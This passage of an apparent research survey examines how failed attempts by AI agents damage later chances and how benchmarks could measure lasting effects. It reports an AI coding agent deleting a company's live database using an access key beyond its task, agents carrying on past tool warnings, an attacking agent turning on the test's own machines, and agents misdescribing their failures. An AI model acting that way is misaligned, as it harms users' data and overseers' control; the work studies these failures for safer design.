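Sometimes an agent fails in the same way even after a perfect reset. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on puzzle games in which a careless move can make a level unsolvable. In Bolt Unscrew, for example, the player frees boards by moving their screws into a few spare holes. Filling the last spare hole without freeing a board leads to a dead end. The game gives no notice of the dead end and rejects every further move until the player restarts the level.

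Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 such dead ends. It recovered in eight without a hint, and in 23 when told that the board needed recovery. In two thirds of the runs without a hint, it mistook the rejected moves for missed clicks. A benchmark that restarted the level automatically would not have tested whether the agent could recognise a dead end.

Restarting the level didn't help the agent complete it. Zhang and colleagues retried each of 24 failures three times from the same clean board. The agent had no memory of the failure in one retry, the full record in another, and a summary it had written itself in the third. None of these 72 retries succeeded, nor did any of 54 more retries that also included two weaker models. In 79% of retries, the agent reached exactly the same dead end as before.

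The robots in an earlier section also repeated their mistakes, but displaced objects may have been part of the cause. In this test the board was reset before each retry, and in a third of the retries so was the agent's memory. The retries failed because the agent kept making the same bad choices that had made its first attempt unlikely to succeed. Because no version ever succeeded, the test can't show whether remembering a failure helps or hurts the agent's chance of completing a level it can sometimes solve.

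The summaries suggest why memory helped so little. In all 24, the agent blamed the failure on missed clicks or missing information and never mentioned that the spare holes had run out. In 15, it recommended that the next attempt resume the failed one.

A human player also got stuck often, in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels, compared with 173 of 439 for the agents. The human faced more of the hard levels, but solved every one of them. On one level, the player filled all four spare holes on the first try, changed the opening moves on the second and succeeded on the third. GPT-6 Astra, which could write code to help, freed no boards in its first five attempts at this level and solved it on the eighth. Being slow to change plans leaves less time for later attempts, since all attempts at a series of levels share a 60-minute limit.

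### Separating damaged files from a misleading memory

An agent may do worse on its second attempt because its files are damaged or because its memory of the first attempt misleads it. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to know which is responsible. Testers can separate them by starting from the same failure and varying the files and the memory independently.

| Files | Memory of the failure | What can make the second attempt harder than a first attempt |
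|---|---|---|
| Restored | Cleared | Nothing |
| Restored | Kept | A misleading memory |
| Left as they were | Cleared | Damaged files |
| Left as they were | Kept | Both |

The difference between the first two rows gives the effect of memory alone, which can be positive if the agent learns from its failure. VRL-Bench and the puzzle retries both make this comparison. The difference between the first and third rows gives the effect of damaged files. LongDS-Bench comes close to measuring this by clearing stored results while the agent keeps its conversation, but it also removes correct results.

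The third and fourth rows show how memory of a failed attempt affects agents when the damage from it remains. In Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), agents take over command-line tasks that a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, has already failed. The agents did worse with a summary of the failed attempt than with the files alone, and worst with the full record of its actions. These results concern another model's mistakes, and the agents tested are now more than a year old.

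Letta also reports that the average score fell from 26.3% in the original benchmark to 11.2% in the recovery version. The recovery version contains only tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed, which are probably harder on average, so the scores might have fallen even with clean files. Running the same agents from a fresh start on just those tasks would show how much of the drop the leftovers from the failed runs caused. The ranking also changed. GPT-5 scored 20.2% in the original version, well behind Claude 4 Sonnet's 34.8%, but came first in the recovery version, where Sonnet was third.

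*ContinuityBench* (2026) also varies how much an agent knows about earlier work. It interrupts a run and resumes it from the current state of the environment. But an interrupted run isn't necessarily a failed one, so the files may be incomplete without being damaged.

Deleting the record of a failure has its own risks. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models on single failed tool calls. When they replaced the failed call in the conversation with a note about it, Llama models did very badly at stopping after errors that no retry could fix. Keeping the failed call and adding the same note after it avoided the problem. Woo and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with very small models, in which a record of a failed call raised the chance of repeating it from 6% to 54%. But the models repeated the call most often when they retried with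 no record of the failure.

Zhuang and colleagues tried to separate the causes by switching off one part of their rewind system at a time.

| What happened when GPT-5.4 rewound | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files and conversation went back, and the agent kept a note | 87.8% |
| The conversation stayed as it was | 65.9% |
| The agent kept no note | 51.2% |
| The files stayed as they were | 43.9% |

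The last figure is lower than the 62.2% for agents that simply continued, whose files also stayed as they were, so damaged files alone can't explain it. If only the conversation goes back, the agent may think it hasn't yet made an edit that is already in its files. If only the files go back, the agent remembers edits that no longer exist. Both versions therefore measure the effect of this mismatch between conversation and files as well as that of the leftovers.

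Telling the agent what state its files are in would reduce the mismatch. Panigrahy and colleagues did this by describing the tools' actual state to the agent. Successes rose from 24 to 26 out of 30, but this difference is too small to prove much.

The four versions of the rewind system were also tested over whole runs, so their second attempts didn't start from the same failures. In the 50 paired runs they did, but the comparison was only between agents that could rewind and agents that couldn't. Starting all four combinations of files and memory from those 50 failures, with an accurate description of the files each time, would separate the effects of files and memory much more cleanly.

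## What the cases share and where they differ

Every case so far fits a model with three parts: a *state*, the chance of success in that state, and a rule for how a failure changes the state. For an account with a lockout, the state is the number of wrong passwords since the last successful login, and the chance of success drops to zero when that number reaches the limit. For a small trader, the state is the money left. For someone who writes to strangers, it is the reader's opinion of the sender. A reset returns the state to its starting value, so every attempt made right after a reset has the same odds.

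The rule can involve chance. Suppose each of 100 attackers has a 30% chance of success per attempt, and each failure carries a 50% chance that the defenders shut the attacker out. On average, 70 attackers fail the first attempt and 35 of them still have access, so h_2 is 15%, half of h_1. Likewise, h_3 is about 6%. These averages fall with each attempt, although each attacker's own odds stay at 30% until they drop to zero. The conditional success rates are enough to calculate the overall chance of success, but an attacker deciding whether to continue needs to know whether they have been shut out.

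The state can also change for reasons unrelated to the attempts. This distinction matters in *bandit problems*, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a music service. Listeners may tire of a genre because the service keeps recommending it, or the songs may go out of date. If payoffs only fall, the paper's method does nearly as well as possible in both situations, and its user doesn't need to know which one applies. Earlier work had shown that no method can do this if payoffs may also rise, as they do in *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift* (2025), which studies options that improve with use. Deciding when to stop is therefore probably harder for an agent that may learn from its failures than for one whose odds can only get worse.

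### What a failure takes away

| Case | What the agent loses | Shape of the loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked account | All odds of success | Threshold | By itself if the lock is timed, otherwise when someone restores access |
| Rate limit | Time | Threshold | By itself, often within seconds |
| Overloaded service | Odds | Gradual, then stuck | Sometimes only after engineers cut the load |
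| Duplicate booking | Part of the prize | Immediate | At the cost of a cancellation |
| Crashed service | Odds | Threshold | After a restart, but never for that exploit if the owner installs a patch |
| Objects out of place | Odds | Gradual or a dead end | When a person or robot puts them back |
| Used-up sample | Tries | One at a time, then a dead end | Never, if the sample is irreplaceable |
| Missed time window | Tries, sometimes part of the prize | Threshold | At the next window, if there is one |
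| Lost money | Size of later stakes, then tries | Gradual, then a dead end | Through later profits or a backer |
| Reader's trust | Odds | Gradual, then a threshold | Through a good message, if the reader opens it |
| Damaged files or misleading memory | Odds | Gradual or a dead end | Through a reset or a return to an earlier state |

An agent can't tell from its own results that it is approaching a threshold, but it could notice the trend of a gradual loss in time to respond. Some losses don't affect the odds of success. For example, a customer with two hotel bookings has a room but must cancel the extra booking.

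| Case | Can the agent see the damage coming? | What a failure can teach | Who else it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked account | Only if it knows the limit | That one password is wrong | The account's owner |
| Rate limit | Yes, if the service publishes the limit | How long to wait | Anyone who shares the allowance |
| Overloaded service | Rarely, since it sees only its own errors | Little | Every user |
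| Duplicate booking | Only if it checks, and the check may be out of date | Nothing, if the agent never finds out | The customer and the hotel |
| Crashed service | Partly, from the type of exploit | That a guess about memory was wrong | The service's users |
| Objects out of place | Sometimes | Which movement went wrong | Usually nobody |
| Used-up sample | Yes, by counting what is left | Which conditions don't work | The sample's owner |
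| Missed time window | Yes, if it knows the schedule | What to repair or change | Others who depend on the result |
| Lost money | Yes, from its balance | What customers won't buy | Backers and suppliers |
| Reader's trust | Rarely, since readers may just fall silent | Little without a reply | Other senders |
| Damaged files or misleading memory | Sometimes | What an error message reveals | Whoever takes over the work |

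An agent may go ahead even when it could foresee the damage. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. Each pair has one task in which the agent should act and another in which a single change, such as a failed tool or a conflict between two records, means it should refuse or ask for clarification. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

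In some tasks, the problem became visible only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool had already returned a warning and the agent carried on. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that required such an action and in 61.8% of those that asked only for information.

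Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and each model attempted each task once. The scores overstate how often agents did damage, because an agent also failed if it took no harmful step but never explained why it had stopped.

Agents can also fail to notice that they are already in a dead end. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that agents rarely recognised when a goal was impossible, although they almost never gave up on a possible one.

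The column on what a failure can teach is also optimistic for some agents. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), telling small language models not to repeat a failed tool call didn't change how often they did so. Blocking the exact call reduced repetition, but the agents didn't complete more tasks. The block forced them to try something different without giving them any information about what would work.

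### The effective number of tries

The *effective number of tries* makes it possible to compare series with different odds. It is the number of independent attempts that would give the same overall chance of success. If p is the chance on the first attempt, n independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to P, the overall chance in the actual series, and solving for n gives

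effective number of tries = log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

In the first section's example, the odds start at 20% and halve after each failure, so an agent with five attempts succeeds 34.1% of the time. The effective number of attempts is log(0.659) / log(0.8), or about 1.9.

In the formula, attempt i adds log(1 − h_i) / log(1 − p) to the total. The first attempt counts as 1, the second as 0.47, the third as 0.23, the fourth as 0.11 and the fifth as 0.06. Even an unlimited number of attempts would add up to only 1.93.

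The table applies the formula to other examples from earlier sections.

| Series | Attempts | First attempt | Overall | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from a list of 20 passwords, with a lock after five | 20 | 5% | 25% | 5.6 |
| Writing to a reader who stops after two poor messages | 5 | 40% | 64% | 2.0 |
| Attacking a network where 10% of failures end access | 10 | 30% | 80% | 4.6 |
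| The same, where 50% of failures end access | 10 | 30% | 46% | 1.7 |
| Robot opening a door, without resets | 5 | 47% | 81% | 2.6 |
| Robot poking a cube, without resets | 5 | 36% | 37% | 1.0 |
| USEagent fixing software, with a fresh start each time | 5 | 33% | 50% | 1.7 |

The five permitted passwords give slightly better odds than five independent guesses because the agent never repeats one. The robot figures come from experiments by Hao and colleagues, who also found that success levelled off as they allowed more attempts.

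A low effective number doesn't prove that failures lowered the odds of later attempts. USEagent's five attempts had an effective number of only 1.7, lower than in the series where every failure halves the odds, because its p and P are averages over easy and hard tasks. The robot figures partly have the same problem. The formula measures the effect of failures only if p and P describe the same task, or tasks of equal difficulty.

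*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves a general version of this point. If attempts share a condition such as task difficulty, pass@k can't be higher than the independent formula predicts, and pass^k can't be lower. The paper suggests using the gap in pass^k as a warning sign. In the earlier example, the agent has a 90% chance on easy tasks and a 10% chance on hard ones, so two attempts at the same task both succeed 41% of the time on average, instead of the 25% expected under independence. The gap correctly shows that the attempts share a condition, but no failure in this example reduced the agent's chance of success on a later attempt.

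Some researchers use a different effective number for repeated attempts:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same task. *UpSkill* (2026) offers the formula as a crude rule of thumb. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) takes the same correction from survey statistics, where it describes how precisely a group of related answers measures an average, not the chance of at least one success. In the example with easy and hard tasks, ρ is 0.64, so 20 attempts count as 1.5 by this formula. They count as 4.0 by the formula based on P, because repeated attempts eventually succeed on many of the hard tasks.

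The correlation formula also ignores the order of the attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* assumes that this order carries no information, which means ρ can't be negative, so the result can't exceed k. The formula therefore can't describe an agent whose failures improve its later odds.

The formula based on P has a precedent in genetics, where researchers test many related sites at once. *Estimation of a significance threshold for epigenome‐wide association studies* uses an expression of the form 1 − (1 − α)^m to find how many independent tests would produce the same risk of a false alarm.

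### When learning outweighs damage

A failed attempt can do damage and still help the agent choose what to try next. Suppose exactly one of five methods will repair a machine, and each is equally likely to be the right one. An engineer tries them one at a time, and each failed repair may ruin the machine permanently. The table shows h_i for different levels of this risk, counting a ruined machine as a failure.

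| Attempt | No risk | 10% risk per failure | 20% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 22.5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 33% | 26% | 20% | 7% |
| 4 | 50% | 32% | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 100% | 42% | 20% | 2% |
| Overall chance of success | 100% | 82% | 67% | 39% |
| Effective number of tries | No finite number | 7.7 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

Learning outweighs damage when the risk is 10%, but the reverse is true at 50%. At 10%, the odds more than double over the series, and five attempts are equivalent to almost eight independent ones.

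At 20%, the two effects cancel exactly. A tester who saw a steady 20% success rate might conclude that failures had no effect, although each one ruled out a method and put the machine at risk. The tester could separate the effects by letting the engineer keep the list of failed methods and supplying a new machine after each attempt. The results would then match the no-risk column.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, measured how well an agent learns from failures that do no lasting damage. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on series of up to three attempts at the same task, which was reset before each attempt. After a failure, the agent wrote advice for its next attempt, and the training rewarded early attempts partly for helping later ones succeed. On the puzzle game Minesweeper, this agent solved 44% of boards on the first attempt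 and 74% within three. The best agent with ordinary training solved 52% on the first attempt and 55% within three.

The effective numbers are 2.3 and 1.1. A test with one attempt would have reversed the ranking of the two agents. Ordinary training had made one agent's moves less varied, which probably explains why it gained so little from trying again. For the other agent, the first mine would have ended the series without a reset, but it got the same board on each attempt and could use what it learned from hitting a mine in the next game.

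People's failures also show a mixture of learning and repetition. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, as well as startups and attacks by terrorist organisations. In all three datasets, the second-to-last attempt in a run of failures was better on average than the first, though the evidence for startups was weaker. Yet long runs of failures were more common than expected from luck or steady learning.

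Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which each attempt has many parts, such as the budget and the research plan in a grant application. For each part, a person either writes a new version or reuses the best of their last few. Someone who looks back at enough earlier attempts keeps the good parts and improves, while someone who looks back at too few keeps replacing parts that were already good. In the model, a small difference in how many earlier attempts people consider can determine whether they keep improving or stagnate.

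The data fit several of the model's predictions. People who eventually succeeded made first attempts about as good as those of people who never did, but they improved on the second and began trying again more quickly. However, Yin and colleagues grouped people by whether they eventually succeeded rather than running an experiment, so the successful group may have had advantages, such as better advice from colleagues, that didn't show in the first attempt.

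### When a fresh target restores independence

An agent that has spoiled its chances with one target may be able to start again with another. If it has a chance P of succeeding with each target, however many attempts that takes, its chance of succeeding with at least one of m targets is

1 − (1 − P)^m

If the chance of success halves after each failure, five attempts at one target succeed 34% of the time. With five such targets, the chance of at least one success is 88%, and with ten it is 98%. The figures for multiple targets hold if any target will do, the targets' results are independent, and failures on one don't warn the others.

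In this example, retrying the same target is a mistake if trying a new one has no downside. Five attempts at one target give a 34% chance of success, while one attempt at each of five targets gives 67%. An agent that needs a particular customer's approval can't switch targets.

Warnings can remove most of the benefit of having more targets. Suppose that each time the agent uses up its five attempts on a target without success, there is a 50% chance that all the remaining targets learn of it and refuse to respond. The agent's overall chance of success with ten targets is then 51%. If a warning is certain, the chance is 34%, the same as with a single target.

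House sales provide evidence that earlier failures can put off new buyers, since a home that has been for sale for months may have a fault that previous visitors noticed. Sellers in Massachusetts could restart the count of days on the market by relisting the home, until the state banned this in 2006. *Days on market and home sales* (Tucker, Zhang and Zhu, 2013) found that the homes affected by the ban then sold for $16,000 less, relative to homes in Rhode Island, so hiding earlier failures had evidently been valuable to sellers.

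### PocketOS and the 48-hour undo

People can often redesign the rule for how a failure changes the state. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* relays founder Jer Crane's account that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it had a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix this with a single command that deleted a storage volume in nine seconds, without checking whether the live system used the same volume.

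Railway, the company that hosted the data, already had a way to undo such mistakes. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that a person who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to reverse it. The agent instead used Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate. It had found an access key on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account. The command also made the backups appear to be gone.

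Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April. Railway then made all deletions reversible for 48 hours, including those made through its API, and delayed the deletion of backups too. An agent could make the same wrong guess today, but its owner would have two days to undo the result, even if the agent were no more capable or careful than before.

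Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes by how far they can be undone:

- Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file.
- Actions with an exact reverse, such as creating a file that the agent can delete again.
- Actions that the agent can only make up for, such as sending an email and then a correction.
- Actions that nothing can repair at an acceptable cost, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

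Railway's change moved deletion from the last class to the second for 48 hours. Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken an action, better planning can't make its consequences less severe, and that only different tools can, for instance by postponing irreversible steps. This follows almost directly from their definitions, and a better planner could still avoid the action. But changing the tools is a remedy that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

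The boundaries between the classes are not sharp. *POLAR* (2026) describes research that treats reversibility as a matter of degree. It also proposes software that works out the steps for undoing an action before the agent takes it. A person can inspect those steps before approving the action.

An agent can undo an action and still keep what it learned from it. Panigrahy and colleagues mention Rollback-Induced Reflection, which restores an earlier state but keeps the lessons of the failed run. In the repair example, this would turn any column with a risk into the column without one. Rollback helps less in physical tasks because, as Li and colleagues point out, each test of a robot's program uses robot time or a simulator run, even if every object is put back.

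An undo period also helps only if someone notices the mistake before it ends. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, but the loss of a live database is hard to miss. If an agent deletes an old archive on a Friday afternoon and nobody looks for it until Monday, the 48 hours will be over.

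## Designing benchmarks in which failures have lasting effects

The number of failures a test permits can decide which of two agents scores higher. Suppose one agent's tries take an hour each and succeed 30% of the time. Another agent prepares more thoroughly, so its tries take three hours each and succeed 60% of the time. In six hours, the first agent can make six tries and the second can make two.

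If a failure only uses up time, the quick agent has a 1 − 0.7⁶ = 88% chance of success over six tries, and the prepared agent has a 1 − 0.4² = 84% chance over two. If the second failure ends the task, the quick agent's chance falls to 1 − 0.7² = 51%, while the prepared agent's stays at 84% because it only had time for two tries.

| Failures that end the task | Quick tries | Prepared tries |
|---|---|---|
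| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 84% |
| 3 | 66% | 84% |
| 4 | 76% | 84% |
| 5 | 83% | 84% |
| No limit | 88% | 84% |

The quick agent does better only if it can use all six attempts. A benchmark that gives each agent six hours and resets the task after every failure measures the case in the last row. Its ranking is correct for that *retry allowance* (the number of attempts a test permits and what the tester restores between them) but wrong for a task that ends after two failures.

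Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a similar problem with computer memory. In one task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard data tools. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the machine runs out before the agent has written any of its solution. A model that writes the mathematics from scratch can succeed under either limit. Anthropic considers both limits legitimate and asks testers to publish the one they used. It makes sense for testers to publish their retry allowances too.

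### Tests that limit or vary retries

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) varies both the number of attempts and their length. Its score, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when the agent can interact with its environment at most T times in each. Some questions require a minimum number of interactions within one attempt. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may have to look up the director's name and then search for that person, and extra attempts limited to one search each can't replace the second search.

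They ran a small model 64 times on each problem at each of five values of T. With up to five searches per attempt, the original model solved 77 of 100 two-step questions at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for correct answers, solved 81.

A failed search changed nothing, and the same query always returned the same paragraphs. PASS@(k,T) therefore helps a developer choose between more attempts and longer ones, but it doesn't measure damage. By definition, a larger k or T can never lower the score, but on a task with lasting effects, extra steps also give the agent more opportunities to break something.

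A limit on errors comes closer to a lockout. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) describes a simulated workflow with eight operations, each of which requires the agent to pick the right option out of as many as eight. In the main experiment, one wrong choice ended the task. A follow-up allowed 0, 2, 8 or 56 errors over the whole task. Most of the agents were short programs, including two that only guessed.

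| Errors allowed | Guesser that remembers failed options | Guesser that may repeat them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| 56 | 100% | 78.6% |

With no errors allowed, the two guessers have the same tiny chance of finishing, because neither can use what it learns from a mistake. With 56 errors allowed, the first guesser is certain to finish, since it can make at most seven wrong choices in each of the eight operations. But it needed 28 calls on average, compared with eight for a program that always worked out the right option. Allowing errors therefore changes what the test measures, from knowing the answer to searching for it efficiently.

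A wrong choice in this workflow uses up one of the permitted errors and changes nothing else. The study also provides little evidence about how language models use their permitted errors. A very small model completed none of 256 tasks, and a larger GPT model completed 8 of 16.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) presents LLMCert-T, a method that tests whether an agent picks a suitable tool when outsiders have added misleading ones to the catalogue. It counts a retry as a success only if the agent did nothing unsafe before finding a suitable tool. For destructive or irreversible tasks, the first failure is final, because a retry cannot undo harm such as a leaked credential.

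LLMCert-T reports a 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate. The table gives this limit for a test in which useless tools were given labels such as "official".

| Retries | Upper limit on success |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One, with no memory of the failure | 57% |
| One, after the tester removes the failed tool | 63% |
| Two, with a description of what went wrong | 70% |

Two independent choices with a 50% chance each would give a 75% chance of at least one success, so the plain retry helped much less than one would expect from pass@2. The agent probably chose the same misleading label again in many cases, and some requests were harder than others.

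This rule prevents an agent from earning credit after serious harm. It doesn't cover the many milder failures that leave success possible but less likely.

Other tests include failures that do no damage. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejects 10% or 30% of tool calls at random, whatever the agent has done. In a web-browsing test in *Sentry* (2026), an agent stays where it was after a rejected action and can try again. These tests measure how well an agent copes with an error, but not whether its own mistakes make the next attempt harder.

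### Attempt chains with a paired reset

A benchmark could measure this with *attempt chains*, series of attempts at one task with no reset of the environment in between. Researchers have tried most of the parts described below in separate studies, but no published benchmark appears to have combined them.

The agent makes a first attempt, and a checker reports only whether it succeeded. If it failed, the tester makes two copies of the environment, resets one to its starting state and leaves the other as it is. The agent then keeps trying in each copy, under the same rules, until it succeeds, gives up or reaches the limit. The tester resets the first copy before every attempt and never resets the second.

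The agent must either keep its memory of earlier attempts in both series or lose it in both, so that only the environment differs. If the agent keeps its memory, the tester should also tell it what state its files are in.

The two series share their first attempt, so luck on that attempt can't give either an advantage. VRL-Bench also shared first attempts, but it reset the environment every time and varied the agent's notes. Zhuang and colleagues continued two copies of the same failed runs without fully resetting either copy first.

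*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ReScopeBench, the nearest example of a benchmark that runs whole series of tasks without resets. It gives an agent 16 to 32 different tasks in a row in a simulated application, and the results of each task carry over to the next. Each of 20 models went through every series twice with the same starting state, tasks and budgets, keeping its notes from task to task in one run and losing them in the other. Keeping notes raised Kimi K3's average score from 22 to 74 out of 100.

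Paired series are therefore practical on a fairly large scale, with 352 tasks in 18 applications. A benchmark for lasting effects would repeat the same task instead of starting a new one, and vary the reset instead of the notes.

The following results are invented, to show what such a test could report for one agent on 100 tasks.

| | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first attempt (shared) | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
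| Solved on the second | 18 of 60 (30%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Solved on the third | 8 of 42 (19%) | 5 of 51 (10%) |
| Solved within three attempts | 66 | 54 |
| Effective number of tries | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The second attempts start from the same 60 failures, so the difference between 30% and 15% estimates how much the leftovers lower the success rate. The third attempts are harder to compare because the 51 tasks still unsolved in the series without resets probably include some easier ones that the agent has already solved in the other series. This makes the damage look smaller than it is. To measure it properly, the tester would have to copy the environment again after the second failure. The totals of 66 and 54 can be compared directly, since both cover all 100 tasks.

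The reset series also helps testers interpret the effective number of tries. Three attempts with resets are worth only 2.1 independent ones here, because the tasks still unsolved after each round are harder or because the agent repeats its mistakes. Leaving the damage in place lowers the effective number by another 0.6. A tester who had only the second column might attribute the whole shortfall to damage.

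### Penalties based on real limits

A tester can choose penalties that favour a particular agent. Using documented limits partly addresses this problem. For a login task, the tester could use three limits from earlier sections: the Red Hat Linux guide's lock after three failures within 15 minutes, Microsoft's default of ten failures, and NIST's maximum of 100. For a task that involves submitting papers, the tester could use arXiv's limit of two submissions a month.

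Reporting the results under several limits is better still. If one agent leads under all of them, the choice of limit doesn't affect which agent comes first. If the order changes, readers who know their own limit can use the point where it changes to choose an agent. In the opening example, the prepared agent is very slightly better for a company whose system shuts an agent out at the fifth failure, while the quick agent is better for one whose system tolerates a fifth failure. Where nobody has published a figure, such as the chance that a security team notices a failed attack, the tester can show results for a range of values from zero to certainty.

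The tester can get some of these results without extra runs. If a limit only counts failures and the agent doesn't know about it, the tester can ignore everything after the third failure in recorded chains. This doesn't work if the agent knows about the limit, because knowing about it might change how the agent acts.

Penalties also have to fit the length of the test. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tried a security system that blocked a client for 15 minutes after it used a planted credential. The main sessions lasted at most 90 seconds, so the block was effectively permanent. A simulated clock like SlowLab's would let an agent wait out such a block without making the test much longer.

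In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent used the planted credential although it already had the right one, and lost its access. Benchmarks should include harmless agents like this one, since a penalty intended for attackers can also stop ordinary work.

The agent must not be able to change the penalty. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacking agent that couldn't reach its targets turned to the systems running the test, including the defender's machine. An agent that got into the failure counter or the saved copies could give itself a reset, so both should be on machines it can't reach.

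### Whether the agent knows the limit

Some agents can adjust to a limit once they know about it. The next table includes the two agents from the opening example and a third that can work either way.

| Agent | No limit on failures | Two failures end the task |
|---|---|---|
| Always makes quick tries | 88% | 51% |
| Always prepares | 84% | 84% |
| Knows the limit and chooses accordingly | 88% | 84% |

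If the flexible agent doesn't know the limit and considers the two cases equally likely, it should prepare. Preparing gives it an 84% chance of success, compared with an average of 70% for quick tries. Running the test with and without a warning would therefore measure both how well the agent uses information about the limit and how carefully it behaves by default.

Only some real limits are public. Microsoft doesn't disclose how its lockouts lengthen, and a reader who has lost interest may simply stop replying. A third version of the test could put the limit in a document that the agent can consult but the prompt doesn't mention.

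Agents may miss limits that nobody points out. ReScopeBench changes some of its applications' rules and file locations without notice, though an agent can discover the changes while working. After the first task affected by a change, no model had correctly recorded more than 38% of the new information. Some models may have detected more than they recorded.

### Separating caution from ability

An agent that stops after one failure may be protecting the account or may have run out of ideas, and a success rate can't show which. The tester should therefore record whether each chain ended in success, at the limit, in a dead end, with a request for help, or because the agent stopped. An agent that makes five attempts when it knows of no limit but two when warned of one is probably being careful. If it makes two in both cases, the warning doesn't explain why it stopped.

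The benchmark also needs tasks in which continuing is the right choice, because otherwise an agent could score well on safety by never retrying.

Combining success and damage in one score requires deciding how much weight to give the damage. Suppose one agent completes 60% of its tasks and damages something in 20%, while another completes 50% and damages nothing. The first is better only if the harm from each damaging incident is, on average, less than half the value of a completed task. A hospital and a hobbyist would judge that harm very differently, so the benchmark should report both rates and let users weigh them.

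### Counting dead ends and damage

In a small simulated world, a program can identify dead ends exactly. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) uses one in which stepping on a trap or wasting too many steps makes the goal unreachable. After any series of actions, the tester can compute whether the task is still solvable and how many spare steps the agent has left. The same study also uses household tasks with no irreversible actions, where the agent can fail only by running out of steps. Such tasks would be a poor choice for measuring damage. Tasks in which an agent can make an irreversible mistake, as METR defines it, would be a better start.

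Real software is usually too complicated for this calculation. Instead, a tester could give the environment to an expert or a stronger agent after the chain ends. If they complete the task, the chain hadn't reached a dead end. If they fail, the task may still have been possible, so this method gives only an upper limit on the number of dead ends.

To find other damage, the tester can compare the final state with the correct one. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), agents made 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. An attempt passed only if it made exactly the required changes to the database and no incorrect extra ones. This test gives only a pass or a fail, but the same comparison could list everything the agent got wrong. In the Bank-World example from the first section, that list would include the second set of fees and the missing $344.20.

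Differences from the expected state don't always matter to the customer. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that checks the final database. The participants judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants were playing a role, and some of τ-bench's tasks and checks have known faults, so the disagreement may be smaller elsewhere. People should still review a sample of what the software counts as damage.

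### Simulated customers are too patient

Many benchmarks use a language model to play the customer, which is cheap and easy to repeat. Zhou and colleagues compared people with 31 such simulators on the same 165 tasks. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers volunteered more information at once and made fewer accusations when something went wrong. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people.

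In an ordinary benchmark, this makes the task somewhat too easy. It is a bigger problem in a test of lasting effects, because a bad first answer barely lowers the chance of later success if the customer never loses patience.

Testers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Asking the simulator to behave more like a person may not help either. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more lifelike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 71 to 65 out of 100.

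A fixed rule may work better than a language model for deciding when the simulated customer ends the conversation, which is the behaviour that matters most here. For example, the model could write the customer's messages while a separate program ends the conversation after the second poor answer. The rule is crude, but everyone can see it, and the tester can change the limit.

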